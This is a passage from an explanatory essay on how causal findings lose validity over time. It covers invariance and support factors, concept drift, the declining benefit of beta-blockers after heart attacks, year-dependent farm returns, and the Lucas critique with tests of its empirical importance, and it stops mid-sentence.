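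In an invented example, two shops, A and B, each charge their own cost plus half the other's price. Solving the two rules together gives a second description, in which each price depends only on the two costs. Then shop A stops taking B's price into account.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of shop A | A's cost + 0.5 × B's price | A's cost |
| Rule of shop B | B's cost + 0.5 × A's price | B's cost + 0.5 × A's price |
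| A's price, from costs alone | 1.33 × A's cost + 0.67 × B's cost | A's cost |
| B's price, from costs alone | 0.67 × A's cost + 1.33 × B's cost | 0.5 × A's cost + B's cost |

Before the change, both descriptions fit the same prices equally well. Afterwards, one of the two rules still holds, but all four coefficients in the description from costs alone are out of date. B's rule also implies that B would respond if a regulator intervened to fix A's price, whereas the description from costs alone contains no link between the two prices. Haavelmo likewise argues that, in a system of any size, replacing one of the original equations generally changes the whole solved system.

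If mechanisms are independent in this sense, we can meaningfully say that one part of a model has expired and the rest has not. The argument from incompleteness obscures this distinction, because it treats the whole model as wrong when one part is missing a variable. But independence is an assumption, and Woodward does not claim that the growth of real plants would satisfy it. Even if someone could change each mechanism separately, historical events may change several at once. Higher wages, for example, might lead patients to buy cars and taxi drivers to leave the trade in the same few years.

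### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is less confident that much carries over. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), she argues that the causal principles used in policy are local because they depend on the social arrangements that produce them. She compares three toasters. All of them make toast, but knowing how one works inside is a poor guide to the others. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) quotes Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie as saying that causal principles differ "from place to place and from time to time".

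Leaving out the labels for individuals, she writes a typical causal principle as

$$Y = a + bX + W$$

where $X$ is the policy, $Y$ the outcome and $W$ the contribution of other causes. It is tempting to treat $b$ as a fixed number, and Cartwright counts her own earlier work and Woodward's among the examples. But a policy is rarely enough to produce its effect alone. It needs support factors, and $b$ stands for all of them together. In the voucher model, $b$ is 0.25 for a patient without a car and 0 for a patient with one, so lacking a car is a support factor. A trial reveals only the average of $b$ among the people in it. That average will be the same elsewhere if every combination of support factors is equally common there. Otherwise a match would be, as she puts it, "an accident of the numbers".

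Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers about feeding and supplied extra food in rural areas with about 9 million people. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed between half and three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes there. A programme in Bangladesh copied the design. The charity Save the Children assessed that programme and reported that after six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with it as in areas without it, although carers in the programme areas knew more about looking after children.

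The usual explanation has two parts. First, families often gave the child the project's food in place of its normal share, which then went to somebody else. Second, the mothers who attended the lessons often did not decide what the child ate, because men did the shopping and, in many joint households, the mother-in-law was in charge. Observers proposed this explanation after the programme's disappointing results, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the finding that, in more conservative areas, women who lived with their mothers-in-law were less likely to take part.

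The fact that men do the shopping in rural Bangladesh doesn't mean that the evaluators in Tamil Nadu misunderstood Tamil Nadu. If the same customs had spread through Tamil Nadu ten years later, the original finding would still have been correct for its time. The argument from incompleteness seems more tempting for changes over time than for differences between places, because a place keeps its name while its conditions change.

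In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright argues that a result from one setting counts as evidence about another only if the policy can play the same causal role in both, and at least some individuals in the new setting have the complete set of support factors. The same requirements apply when the two settings are one place at different times. A town where everybody owns a car would fail the second requirement, even if rides worked exactly as they did in the trial.

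### Whether deeper relationships last longer

These writers agree that a causal relationship can be correct without being universal, but they disagree about whether looking for more basic relationships will uncover more durable ones. Haavelmo thinks economists should look, since any set of relationships may follow from a more basic set that withstands more changes. Woodward goes further and holds that the wider the range over which a relationship is invariant, the deeper the explanations it can provide. But if stability is what makes an explanation deep, then deep explanations appeal to stable relationships by definition. Whether a theory about basic human motives will outlast a rough rule about taxi vouchers is still an empirical question.

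Cartwright suspects that social life contains few durable relationships. She quotes Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, who thought that economics probably has few genuinely deep and stable parameters. One candidate is how much more people work when their pay rises temporarily. Economists have estimated this by studying vendors at baseball stadiums, who can expect to earn more when the crowd is large, and bicycle messengers in Zurich, who received higher commission for a month. Cartwright does not know whether this quantity is stable. She argues that such studies can measure a stable parameter if there is one, but cannot establish that one exists.

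She also shows that a principle can hold very widely and still be of little help. Perhaps in both India and Bangladesh, better knowledge improves a child's nutrition if the person who has it provides extra food, controls what the family buys and who eats it, and puts the child first. To predict anything from this, a planner has to find out who that person is in each place. The general principle is more stable than "teach the mothers", but it leaves the planner uncertain whether the mothers fit the description.

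A surface relationship can even outlast the mechanism behind it. When an electrician replaces a filament bulb with an LED, the switch still turns on the light. A hot enough filament still glows, but this no longer explains why the room lights up. Haavelmo writes that an equation may still hold after whatever it rested on has failed, but that it then has to follow from another model.

So even a deep relationship can go out of date, depending on what changes. The 25-point benefit is a safer guide than the 20-point average in a town where people are buying cars, but neither is safe in a town where taxis are failing. Haavelmo recommends looking for relationships that hold under the changes most likely to occur. He calls finding them an art that depends on intuition and factual knowledge rather than analysis.

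### What the authority could have learned

The argument from incompleteness does identify a real weakness in some models. "Vouchers raise attendance by 20 points" could be a claim about one year's patients, which was true, or about patients in general, which was never true. Without a stated range, nobody can tell whether the claim was ever correct. Somebody can, however, compare the town six years later with the claim "Vouchers add 25 points among people without a car, when the clinic sees patients in person and taxis normally come on time." This claim includes the conditions that the effect is known or suspected to depend on, and it doesn't need to include everything that could go wrong.

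Whether the authority is to blame for a failure is a separate question that depends on what it could have found out. Some patients in the trial had cars and others did not. If the authority calculated only the average effect and was then caught out by rising car ownership, it could have learned from its own data that the vouchers helped only patients without cars. The reliability of taxis never varied during the trial, so the data could not have shown that it mattered, but a few calls to taxi firms just before the rollout, long after the trial, would have uncovered the problem. Nobody could have planned for a video service that did not yet exist. Although the authority could have avoided the first two failures, all three are transfer failures, because the vouchers did at learning time what the authority believed they did.

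## Changes in the environment that nobody aimed at the agent

In the voucher example, households bought cars, taxis became unreliable and the clinic changed how it saw patients, all for reasons that had nothing to do with vouchers. Each is a case of drift, a change in the environment that is not a response to the agent. Researchers who build prediction software use the term "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the distribution of the data. Their term also covers responses to the agent, such as the new tricks fraudsters use to get past a fraud detector.

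Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, define drift as a change in the causal model that generates the data. Most of their categories correspond to a change in structure, function or randomness. They prefer this definition because different changes can look alike in the data. In one of their examples, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe illness becomes more common, the recorded association between treatment and recovery can change, even though the treatment's effect at each level of severity has not.

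Barboza and colleagues add that the average effect of the treatment changes too, but this is true only if the treatment helps some patients more than others. If it helps all patients equally, more severe illness lowers the recovery rate without changing the gain from the treatment, like the flu season in the voucher example.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classifies drift by how the new state replaces the old one. Sudden drift happens at an identifiable moment, as when the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought. In gradual drift, the new state becomes increasingly common, whereas incremental drift passes through intermediate states. If a punctual taxi firm loses trips year by year to an unpunctual one, the drift is gradual, and if a single firm arrives a little later every year, it is incremental. An authority that sees only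 average attendance could hardly tell the two apart. In recurring drift, an earlier state comes back.

Slow changes are hard to notice even when somebody is looking for them. Suppose the share of patients without a car falls by 10 percentage points a year, from 80% to 20% over six years, and the average effect of a voucher therefore falls by 2.5 points a year. If the authority compared 500 patients with vouchers and 500 without every year, chance alone could easily shift the result by six points in either direction, so it could not reliably detect the fall in any single year. After four years the effect would be down by 10 points, slightly more than chance would usually produce between two such comparisons.

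Recurring drift can make a new result less accurate than an old one. Vouchers might help more in winter, when waiting for a bus is unpleasant. A winter trial would then overstate their effect in July but be about right again by December. If the authority repeated the trial in July and scrapped the scheme because of the result, that result would underestimate the vouchers' effect in December.

### When a background condition becomes rare

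Most of the harm from drift probably comes from changes in how common a background condition is, while the effect within each group stays the same. This happened in the example when patients bought cars. The authority could have followed patients without cars for years and seen no change in how well the vouchers worked for them.

One reason to expect this pattern is that an intervention often works by making up for something missing or damaged, and the agent is seldom the only one working on the problem. Bus companies and employers who raise wages also help people reach a clinic, for reasons unrelated to the vouchers. The more they help, the less difference a voucher makes. Something similar seems to have happened with a standard heart drug.

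### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower its demand for oxygen. In a heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, and muscle that dies does not grow back. A large attack can leave the heart weak and prone to failure or dangerous rhythms.

Freemantle and colleagues (1999), in *beta Blockade after myocardial infarction*, pooled randomised trials with 54,234 patients. In the long-term trials, the odds of death were 23% lower with a beta-blocker (95% confidence interval 15% to 31%). They estimated that treating 42 patients for two years would prevent one death. In the short-term trials, the reduction was 4%, which chance could explain. Freemantle and colleagues concluded that doctors were prescribing the drugs too rarely.

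Meanwhile, hospitals treating heart attacks began to reopen blocked arteries routinely (reperfusion) and to prescribe aspirin and cholesterol-lowering statins. *Clinical outcomes with β-blockers for myocardial infarction* (Bangalore, Makani and colleagues, 2014) gathered 60 trials with 102,003 patients and divided them by era. A trial counted as reperfusion-era if more than half of its patients had their arteries reopened or received aspirin or a statin. Among trials in acute heart attacks, beta-blockers reduced mortality by about 14% in the earlier era (rate ratio 0.86, interval 0.79 to 0.94). In the reperfusion era, there was no clear benefit (0.98, 0.92 to 1.05). A difference this large between the eras would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

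In the reperfusion era, the drugs no longer clearly reduced deaths. They still prevented one further heart attack for every 209 patients treated, apparently within the first 30 days, but they also caused one additional case of heart failure for every 79.

This comparison concerns acute heart attacks, so the 14% is not an update of the 23% that Freemantle and colleagues found for long-term treatment. It also does not isolate the effect of reopening arteries, because a trial could qualify for the later group through aspirin or statin use alone.

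*Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) pooled five newer trials that tested long-term treatment directly, with 17,801 patients and a median follow-up of 3.6 years. In all of these patients, the heart's main chamber pumped out at least 50% of its blood with each beat, which counts as a normal ejection fraction. Death, a new heart attack or heart failure occurred in 8.1% of the patients assigned to a beta-blocker and 8.3% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two groups, was 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07).

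The result was different for patients whose hearts pumped slightly less well. ESC's *Hot Line 3* (2025), a report from the congress of the European Society of Cardiology, gives the pooled result for 1,885 patients with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49% from four of the same five trials. One of the three events occurred in 10.7% of the patients on beta-blockers and 14.4% of the others, a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97).

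| Hazard ratio with a beta-blocker | Normal function (50% or more) | Mildly reduced function (40–49%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three events | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Death | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| New heart attack | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Heart failure | 0.87 | 0.71 |

For the individual events, none of the ratios in either column differs clearly from 1.

This suggests that a damaged heart is a background condition for much of the benefit. Reopening an artery quickly saves muscle, so more patients leave hospital with a heart that pumps normally, which would lower the average benefit. In the two pools, beta-blockers prevented an event in 3.7 of every 100 patients with mildly reduced function and in 0.2 of every 100 with normal function. At those rates, the average benefit would be about 2 per 100 if half of all patients had mildly reduced function. In the four trials 13% did, which gives an average of about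 0.7.

The difference between the two groups is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals shows that chance would produce a gap this wide about 7% of the time. But the difference fits the benefit that cardiologists already accept for patients with an ejection fraction below 40%.

The same patient may also gain less from beta-blockers than before, because statins and anti-clotting drugs may now prevent some of the deaths that beta-blockers used to prevent. To find out, we would need to know whether patients with normal heart function benefited in the old trials. *Beta Blocker Use After Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that a review by Yusuf and colleagues found 16 early long-term trials too small to identify which patients benefited. Under either explanation, the environment drifted. Nobody developed statins or artery-opening procedures to make beta-blockers less useful,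 and heart muscle does not evolve resistance to a drug as germs do.

### Other explanations for the lost benefit

Some of the recent evidence still favours beta-blockers. The investigators of two trials in the pool, the Norwegian BETAMI and the Danish DANBLOCK, also analysed their 5,574 patients together. *To β or Not to β?*, a commentary from the American College of Cardiology (ACC), reports that 14.2% of the patients on beta-blockers died or had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 16.3% of the others (hazard ratio 0.85, 0.75 to 0.98). In ACC's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research at ESC Congress* (2025), principal investigator Eva Prescott concludes that the benefit remains relevant despite advances in treatment. Borja Ibáñez, who presented REBOOT, the largest trial in the pool, points out that the supporting evidence predates modern care.

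The conflict is smaller than it looks. The combined analysis used a broader outcome that also included strokes, dangerous rhythms and procedures to restore blood flow, according to *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure*. About 15% of the patients had mildly reduced function, the group in which the other evidence also shows a benefit. The 4,718 with normal function are already among the 17,801 in the larger pool. Deaths hardly differed (4.2% and 4.4%), and most of the benefit came from fewer new heart attacks. Among patients with normal function in the larger pool, the interval for new heart attacks was 0.77 to 1.03, so some protection against them remains possible.

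Another explanation is that doctors now diagnose milder heart attacks. More sensitive blood tests detect attacks that would once have gone unnoticed, and these leave little damage for a drug to offset. This would also be drift, but in what doctors count as a heart attack rather than in how they treat one. If it were the only cause, patients with severe attacks should still benefit. The evidence conflicts for patients whose heart tracing indicates a complete blockage. They had more events with beta-blockers than without in REBOOT, but seemed to be among those who gained most in the combined Norwegian and Danish analysis. Both subgroups were too small to settle the question, so milder diagnoses remain a plausible part of the explanation.

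The design of the recent trials also matters, because patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug. Knowing this can affect whether a doctor orders a procedure, but it can hardly affect the number of deaths. The design could still hide a benefit if many patients assigned to a beta-blocker stopped taking it, or if patients in the other group started. But such switching should also have weakened the result for patients with mildly reduced heart function, and the trials still found a benefit for them.

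The choice of drug is a less likely explanation. Metoprolol was already one of the three best-studied beta-blockers in 1999, and it accounted for 95% of prescriptions in the Norwegian and Danish trials. Most patients in the recent trials took metoprolol or bisoprolol, which act mainly on the heart, and Freemantle and colleagues had found no clear loss of effectiveness with such drugs. The dose is harder to dismiss, because most patients in the Norwegian and Danish trials took only 50 mg of metoprolol. A higher dose might do more, but investigators reported a benefit only in these low-dose trials.

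### Drift or an early overestimate

The estimated size of an effect can also shrink when the effect itself hasn't changed. Researchers and journals prefer to publish striking results, which are often partly due to chance, so later and larger studies find a smaller effect. An agent that relied on the earlier estimate has a learning failure rather than a transfer failure.

Chance alone probably does not explain the difference between the old and recent beta-blocker results. The old long-term trials put the reduction in the odds of death at between 15% and 31%, while the recent pool for patients with normal function rules out a reduction of more than about 11%. The old figure measures odds and the recent one measures hazards, but the two are close when few patients die. The old estimate could still be biased, however narrow its interval. If researchers had left unfavourable trials unpublished,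 pooling the rest would give a precise but exaggerated figure. Flawed blinding is a weaker objection to the old evidence, because Olsson and colleagues separately analysed five long-term metoprolol trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who received the drug.

A better test is to look at people to whom the old conditions still apply. If the early trials overestimated the benefit, it should be small everywhere today, but if conditions have changed, it should persist wherever the old ones remain. The patients with mildly reduced function come close to being such a group, and they still seem to benefit. Bangalore and colleagues provide similar evidence from past trials, which they grouped by the treatment patients received. This evidence is less conclusive because the later trials may also have differed in quality.

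The test works less well when the function has changed. If vouchers now add only 10 points among patients without a car, either taxis have become unreliable or the trial overestimated the vouchers' effect. To find out which, the authority would need to test the vouchers in a place where taxis still come on time. For beta-blockers, this would mean a trial among patients who receive none of the modern treatments, which no ethics committee would allow where those treatments are available.

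Drift and overestimation can also occur together. Perhaps the true reduction in the odds of death was closer to 15% than to 23%, and better care has since removed most of it. Even if the drug still reduced the odds of death by the same percentage, it would now save fewer lives because fewer patients die without it. In the trials that Yusuf and colleagues reviewed, about 10% of patients died without a beta-blocker and 8% with one, a difference of one death for every 50 patients. In the recent pool, only 3.6% of the patients without the drug died, so a full 23% reduction in the odds of death would prevent only about one death for every 120 patients.

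Records of ordinary prescribing can hide the change. *Exploring the Impact of Beta-Blockers Post-Acute Myocardial Infarction* pooled 16 studies of patients with normal heart function, 13 of which simply followed patients who did or did not take the drugs. The odds of death were 27% lower among those who took them. Doctors may prescribe beta-blockers less often to frail patients, which would produce such a difference even if the drugs had no benefit. A health service that used these studies to check whether the old result still held would have wrongly concluded that it did.

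Guidelines have been slow to respond. Bangalore and colleagues called for a reconsideration in 2014. American guidelines issued in 2025 acknowledged REDUCE-AMI, a trial that found no benefit in patients with normal heart function, but kept their recommendations. Jernberg (2026) notes this in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* and calls for a change. However, *Beta-blocker therapy after myocardial infarction* (Cataldo-Miranda, Cao and colleagues, 2026) still describes the benefit for patients with mid-range or normal heart function as unclear in the reperfusion era.

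### Returns that depend on the year

Some changes in the environment, such as the arrival of modern heart care, are unlikely to be reversed, but rainfall changes every year. *External Validity in a Stochastic World* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2019) examined how well one year's return on a farm investment predicts the average return over many years.

The data from India covered farmers in four villages between 2005 and 2011. Official monsoon forecasts led these farmers to invest more or less before planting, depending on their soil. This helped to separate the effect of investment from other differences between farmers. The data from northern Ghana covered 1,352 households in 75 communities over three years. An experiment there had randomly given some farmers cash or rainfall insurance, and these farmers invested more. In one group of villages, the estimated return on investment was 54% in the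 first year, −192% in the second and 248% in the third. Sampling error exaggerates such swings, but after a standard correction the estimates were still 32%, −112% and 146%.

To work out how far a single year can mislead, let $\beta$ be the return in a given year, $s$ the rainfall, and $\alpha$ the increase in the return for each additional unit of rain. If $\alpha$ is a positive constant, the return is within a distance $\delta$ of its average exactly when rainfall is within $\delta/\alpha$ of its own average:

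$$P(|\beta - E(\beta)| \le \delta) = P(|s - E(s)| \le \delta/\alpha)$$

A single year is therefore a poor guide if rainfall varies a lot or if returns are very sensitive to it. Rosenzweig and Udry combined their estimates of this sensitivity with 26 years of rainfall records from an Indian village and 65 years from a weather station in Ghana. For Ghana, they also accounted for the timing of the rain. The chance that one year's return is within 10 percentage points of the average was 1.2% in India and 2% in Ghana. The chance that it is within 50 points was still only 6% in both countries. These figures are upper limits, because prices and pests vary too.

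A margin of 50 points is very narrow for returns this high. In India, an additional rupee invested raised profits by about 6.6 rupees in a year of average rain, a return of over 600%. The same figures imply that in about four years out of ten, the return would be between half and one and a half times the average. The calculation also treats $\alpha$ as exactly known, although it was estimated imprecisely. A single year is still a poor guide, but the 6% figure makes it look worse than it is for a farmer who only wants to know whether investing is profitable.

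Some results from the Ghana experiment are less fragile. *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2019) re-examined how insurance and cash affected farmers' investment decisions and found that the original results changed little after allowing for regional weather shocks. Bad weather can ruin a harvest, and with it the return on farmers' investment, without changing how they respond to insurance.

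Because a researcher can observe many villages at once, Rosenzweig and Udry tried using differences between villages in place of differences between years. They predicted returns in 2010 from the differences between villages in 2009, and the correlation between predicted and actual returns was −0.20. One reason may be that wetter places also tend to be richer, so comparing villages mixes the effect of rain with that of wealth. Predictions for 2011 from two years of data on the same farmers did better, with a correlation of 0.39, but with only 11 groups of villages this could be chance.

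Outside farming, they found that the return to schooling in urban Indonesia rose with the world price of oil. A rise of $16 a barrel between 1998 and 2000 added about 2.5 percentage points to the return. The economist Esther Duflo had estimated a return of about 7% using earnings from 1995. Her estimate was a good guide to the decade partly because the oil price that year was close to the decade's average. If she had used earnings from 2000, her estimate would have been about 1.5 points too high.

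If a farmer correctly measures the return in a wet year and expects the same return in the dry year that follows, that is a transfer failure. A farmer who mistakes the wet-year return for the long-run average has a learning failure instead. Repeating the measurement every year would not help the first farmer much, because last year's rain is a poor predictor of this year's. Both farmers need to know how the return depends on rain and how often each amount of rain falls.

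### Conditions with no history

Researchers can use rainfall records to estimate how often dry years will occur, but they have no such records for a technology that nobody has invented yet. The political scientist Kevin Munger considers the second case the harder problem. In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), he calls a finding's ability to hold in the future its "temporal validity", and the loss of that ability "knowledge decay". His paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own.

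Munger distinguishes changes in the effect on each kind of person from changes in the mix of people. If neither changes, one good study is enough. If only the mix changes, as it did when patients bought cars, researchers can adjust the old result by tracking who is in the population. If the effects themselves change, they have to keep repeating the study. His example of a changing effect is the electoral advantage of incumbents, which may depend on how voters get their news.

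Adjusting for a changing mix of people works only if the original study included every relevant kind of person. Munger argues that the future will always violate this condition because it brings circumstances that no past study could have included, like the clinic's video service. For example, government censorship used to produce favourable media coverage, but it stopped doing so once enough people had camera phones and internet access.

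Taken literally, this would mean that every new circumstance wipes out all earlier knowledge, which Munger admits would be an extreme claim. A new circumstance matters only if the effect depends on it. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* gives the example of a light switch, whose effect we trust because we understand the mechanism and expect it to stay the same. Munger also cites a study that weakens the pessimistic reading. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii used census data from 166 combinations of country and year to study how the sexes of a family's first two children affect whether the parents have more. With data from more than 50 combinations, they could generally predict the effect in others without systematic error. But as Munger points out, a strictly enforced two-child policy would reduce the effect to zero, and data from countries without such a policy would not show this.

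How much this matters depends on how fast conditions change compared with how fast researchers work. Munger thinks that for most of the history of political science, the world changed slowly enough for knowledge to accumulate. He doubts that this is still true of research on online behaviour, where the platform under study may have changed by the time a paper appears. Rubin's *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions* describes later work in which Munger makes the speed of experimentation relative to drift one of the criteria for whether an experiment is repeatable.

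He mainly recommends collecting more descriptive data, even before anyone knows how it will be useful. The Pew Research Center began asking Americans about social media before its political importance was obvious, and researchers have since cited those surveys thousands of times. Scholars who now suspect that social media changed some political effect cannot go back and run surveys for the years that nobody covered.

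## People who change their behaviour when policy changes

People plan around the policies that affect them, whereas rainfall doesn't depend on what farmers decide to invest. Suppose the patients in the voucher trial knew that the free rides would stop after a year. If the authority later promises permanent vouchers, some households may decide that they can manage without a car. They aren't trying to defeat the scheme, but a one-year trial could not have shown how they would respond to a permanent one.

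Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the models governments then used could forecast the next few months but could not compare policies, because people would respond to a new policy in ways that changed the models' equations.

### From decisions to equations

Lucas condensed his argument into a syllogism:

1. The equations of an economic model describe the best decisions people can make in their situation, such as how much a household spends or a firm invests.
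2. The best decision depends on how taxes, prices and other things that matter to people behave over time. If their pattern changes, so does the best decision.
3. A change of policy changes the pattern, and therefore also the equations.

*Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) quotes an analogy from the economist Thomas Sargent. If football's governing body changed the offside rule, the positions players took up under the old rule would be a poor guide to where they would stand under the new one.

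The standard practice that Lucas criticised treats the economy's next state $y_{t+1}$ as a function of its present state $y_t$, policy $x_t$, some fixed numbers $\theta$ and chance $\varepsilon_t$:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Economists estimate $\theta$ from past data, put a new policy in place of $x_t$ and calculate the result. Lucas replaces $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the government's policy rule. A new rule then affects the economy directly, through $x_t$, and also by changing how people behave. A model with a fixed $\theta$ includes only the direct effect.

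Lucas based his argument on how the true relationships change when policy changes, not on errors in economists' estimates of $\theta$. It therefore applies even to a model that was exactly right when it was learned.

He also explained why the models forecast well despite this. Forecasters re-estimated their equations frequently, mostly ignored data from before 1947, and adjusted a forecast when the recent ones had all missed in the same direction. These habits keep a model close to an economy whose relationships are drifting, but they don't help predict what would happen under a policy nobody has tried.

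### The Phillips curve

Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives the Phillips curve as a classic example. The curve describes a pattern in many countries' past data, where inflation tends to be higher when unemployment is lower. Governments hoped to use this pattern to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

In an invented economy, inflation depends on what people expect it to be and on unemployment, all in per cent:

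$$\text{inflation} = \text{expected inflation} + (5 - \text{unemployment})$$

For years the central bank has aimed at 2% inflation, and people have come to expect 2%. Inflation varies a little by accident, so some years had 1% inflation and 6% unemployment, and others had 3% inflation and 4% unemployment. An economist who plots these years finds that they fall exactly on the line inflation = 7 − unemployment. According to this line, the bank can lower unemployment to 3% if it accepts 4% inflation.

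| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new policy | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| First year of the new policy | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Once people expect 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Bank returns to 2%, but nobody believes it will | 4% | 2% | 7% |

In the first year, the policy works as the line predicts. Once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% but inflation stays at 4%. To hold unemployment at 3%, the bank would have to keep inflation two points above whatever people expect, which means 6% once they expect 4%, then 8%, and so on. Returning to 2% inflation would push unemployment above 5% unless people believed the bank's announcement, in which case expected inflation would drop to 2% at once and unemployment would stay at 5%.

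The original line was only ever correct for one kind of intervention, a rise in inflation that people don't expect. An economist who claimed that it also described announced policies would have a learning failure, since a bank that announced 4% inflation in the year of the study would also have failed to get the result the line predicted.

If the bank understood the line correctly but overlooked how its own policy would change expectations, it has a non-interference failure, because expectations would have stayed at 2% if it had done nothing. Others, such as a retailer that planned its prices with the old line, have a transfer failure, because they did nothing to change expectations. The retailer would see 5% unemployment in the third row of the table and predict 2% inflation, when inflation was 4%.

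In this example only the height of the line moves, but Lucas shows that its slope can change as well. In his model, a seller sees the price in her own market but not the general price level. If her price is 10% higher than she expected, either customers want more of her product, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices have risen, which is not. She attributes a share $w$ of the surprise to her own market:

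$$w = \frac{\text{variance of relative prices}}{\text{variance of relative prices} + \text{variance of the general price level}}$$

If the two variances are equal, $w$ is one half, and she responds as though her product had become 5% more valuable. If an erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level, $w$ falls to one quarter, and she responds as though it had become only 2.5% more valuable, so the same surprise raises production half as much. A government that relies heavily on surprising people therefore weakens their response to later surprises.

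### When a policy works better than predicted

People's responses can also make a policy more powerful. Lucas gave the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had assumed that firms expect every tax change to be permanent when they estimated the effect of such credits. But governments that want to stimulate a weak economy offer the credit for a limited time so that firms will bring their purchases forward.

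The figures in this example are invented, except for the cost of capital (14% a year) and the rate at which equipment wears out (15% a year), which Lucas used. The example ignores other taxes. A firm buys a machine for £100, uses it for a year and sells what remains.

- Without a credit, the purchase costs £114 including the cost of capital, and the firm gets £85 back. A year's use costs £29.
- With a permanent credit of 10%, new machines cost £90 this year and next, so used ones are also 10% cheaper. A year's use costs £26.10, a saving of £2.90.
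- With a credit for this year only, the firm pays £90, or £102.60 including the cost of capital. Next year new machines cost £100 again, so it still gets £85 back. A year's use costs £17.60, a saving of £11.40.

The temporary credit gives firms almost four times as much reason to buy this year. In Lucas's own calculation, the credit is absent for five years on average and then available for one. Introducing it has about 4.5 times the effect predicted by assuming the credit is permanent, partly because firms put off buying in the years without a credit in case one is coming. The figure is about 7 in an extreme case, where firms almost always expect a credit next year when there is none now, and never expect a credit to last when there is one. Lucas offered these numbers only as orders of magnitude, and thought 4.5 would be somewhat lower if firms took longer to adjust their equipment. He used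 the same equation for temporary and permanent credits, and changed only what firms expect.

Lucas rejected the hope that people adjust slowly enough for an old model to remain usable for a while. If a government announces a temporary rise in income tax, households that base their spending on long-run income will hardly reduce it. Their spending therefore jumps at once as a share of after-tax income, and a model based on the old share predicts too large a fall in spending from the first month.

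### Looking for the effect in past data

The economists whose models Lucas attacked mostly accepted that policy can change behaviour. Franco Modigliani told an interviewer that he objected only to how Lucas and his allies applied the idea. Edmond Malinvaud thought that people consider a change in economic policy only when it affects them directly. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, both men belonged to a group of Keynesian economists who wanted to know when, if ever, the effect was large enough to matter. A younger group tested the stability of their equations and concluded that Lucas's critique had little practical importance. They instead attributed the high inflation and high unemployment of the 1970s to supply shocks, which can raise both prices and unemployment without any change in how people respond to policy.

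The syllogism cannot settle this, because it implies that the equations will change but not by how much. One way to find out is a test of super-exogeneity, which asks whether a relationship stayed the same when policy changed:

1. Estimate the rule that policy followed, for instance how far the central bank raised interest rates when inflation rose, and check whether it changed at some date. If it never changed, the test can go no further.
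2. Estimate the relationship of interest, such as an equation for inflation, separately before and after that date.
3. Check whether the differences between the two estimates are larger than chance would produce.

If policy changed and the relationship did not, economists call the policy variable super-exogenous for that relationship, and the result is evidence against the critique in that case. In the invented economy, the bank raises its inflation target from 2% to 4%. The economist would find inflation = 7 − unemployment in the early years and inflation = 9 − unemployment once people had adjusted, so the relationship fails the test. If people had kept expecting 2%, the relationship would have stayed at inflation = 7 − unemployment and passed.

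In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Their own tests of UK money demand went against it, as did numerous studies of other relationships.

Most papers that cite a famous argument do not test it, so a shortage of supporting evidence could mean that few people looked. Tests that found no instability are harder to dismiss. But Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, point out that failing to find instability does not prove stability. A relationship that held through past policy changes may not hold through a larger one. It may have held because people form expectations by fixed habit, in which case Lucas's first premise is wrong about them, or because policy never changed enough to make them reconsider.

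### Small policy changes or weak tests

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, investigated whether past policy changes were too small to destabilise equations based only on past data. By one estimate, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.8 points for each additional point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.5 points between 1987 and 1997. That seems a large change, yet several studies had found that such equations remained stable.

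Rudebusch simulated economies in which the Lucas critique was true by construction, because people knew the central bank's rule and looked ahead. Each simulation ran for 30 years under an early rule and another 30 under a later one. He then fitted the kind of backward-looking equations Lucas had warned against and applied the Chow test, a standard test for a break at a known date. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of rules and model.

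The version of the test Rudebusch used raises a false alarm in 5% of cases when nothing has changed. Across his forward-looking economies, it found a break in a median of 6% of samples and never in more than 15.8%. A researcher with 60 years of data would therefore usually have concluded, wrongly, that the equations were stable. Rudebusch attributed this to the changes being small rather than to imprecise estimates, since the average coefficients differed little from one rule to another. The result depended heavily on how strongly he assumed interest rates affect spending, because a stronger effect means that a new interest-rate rule changes everything else more.

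Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, blamed the test instead. The Chow test assumes that the random errors in an equation are equally large before and after the break. In their simulations, a change of policy also shrank the errors. The standard deviation of the errors in the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65. When Lubik and Surico corrected for this, they found the break much more often:

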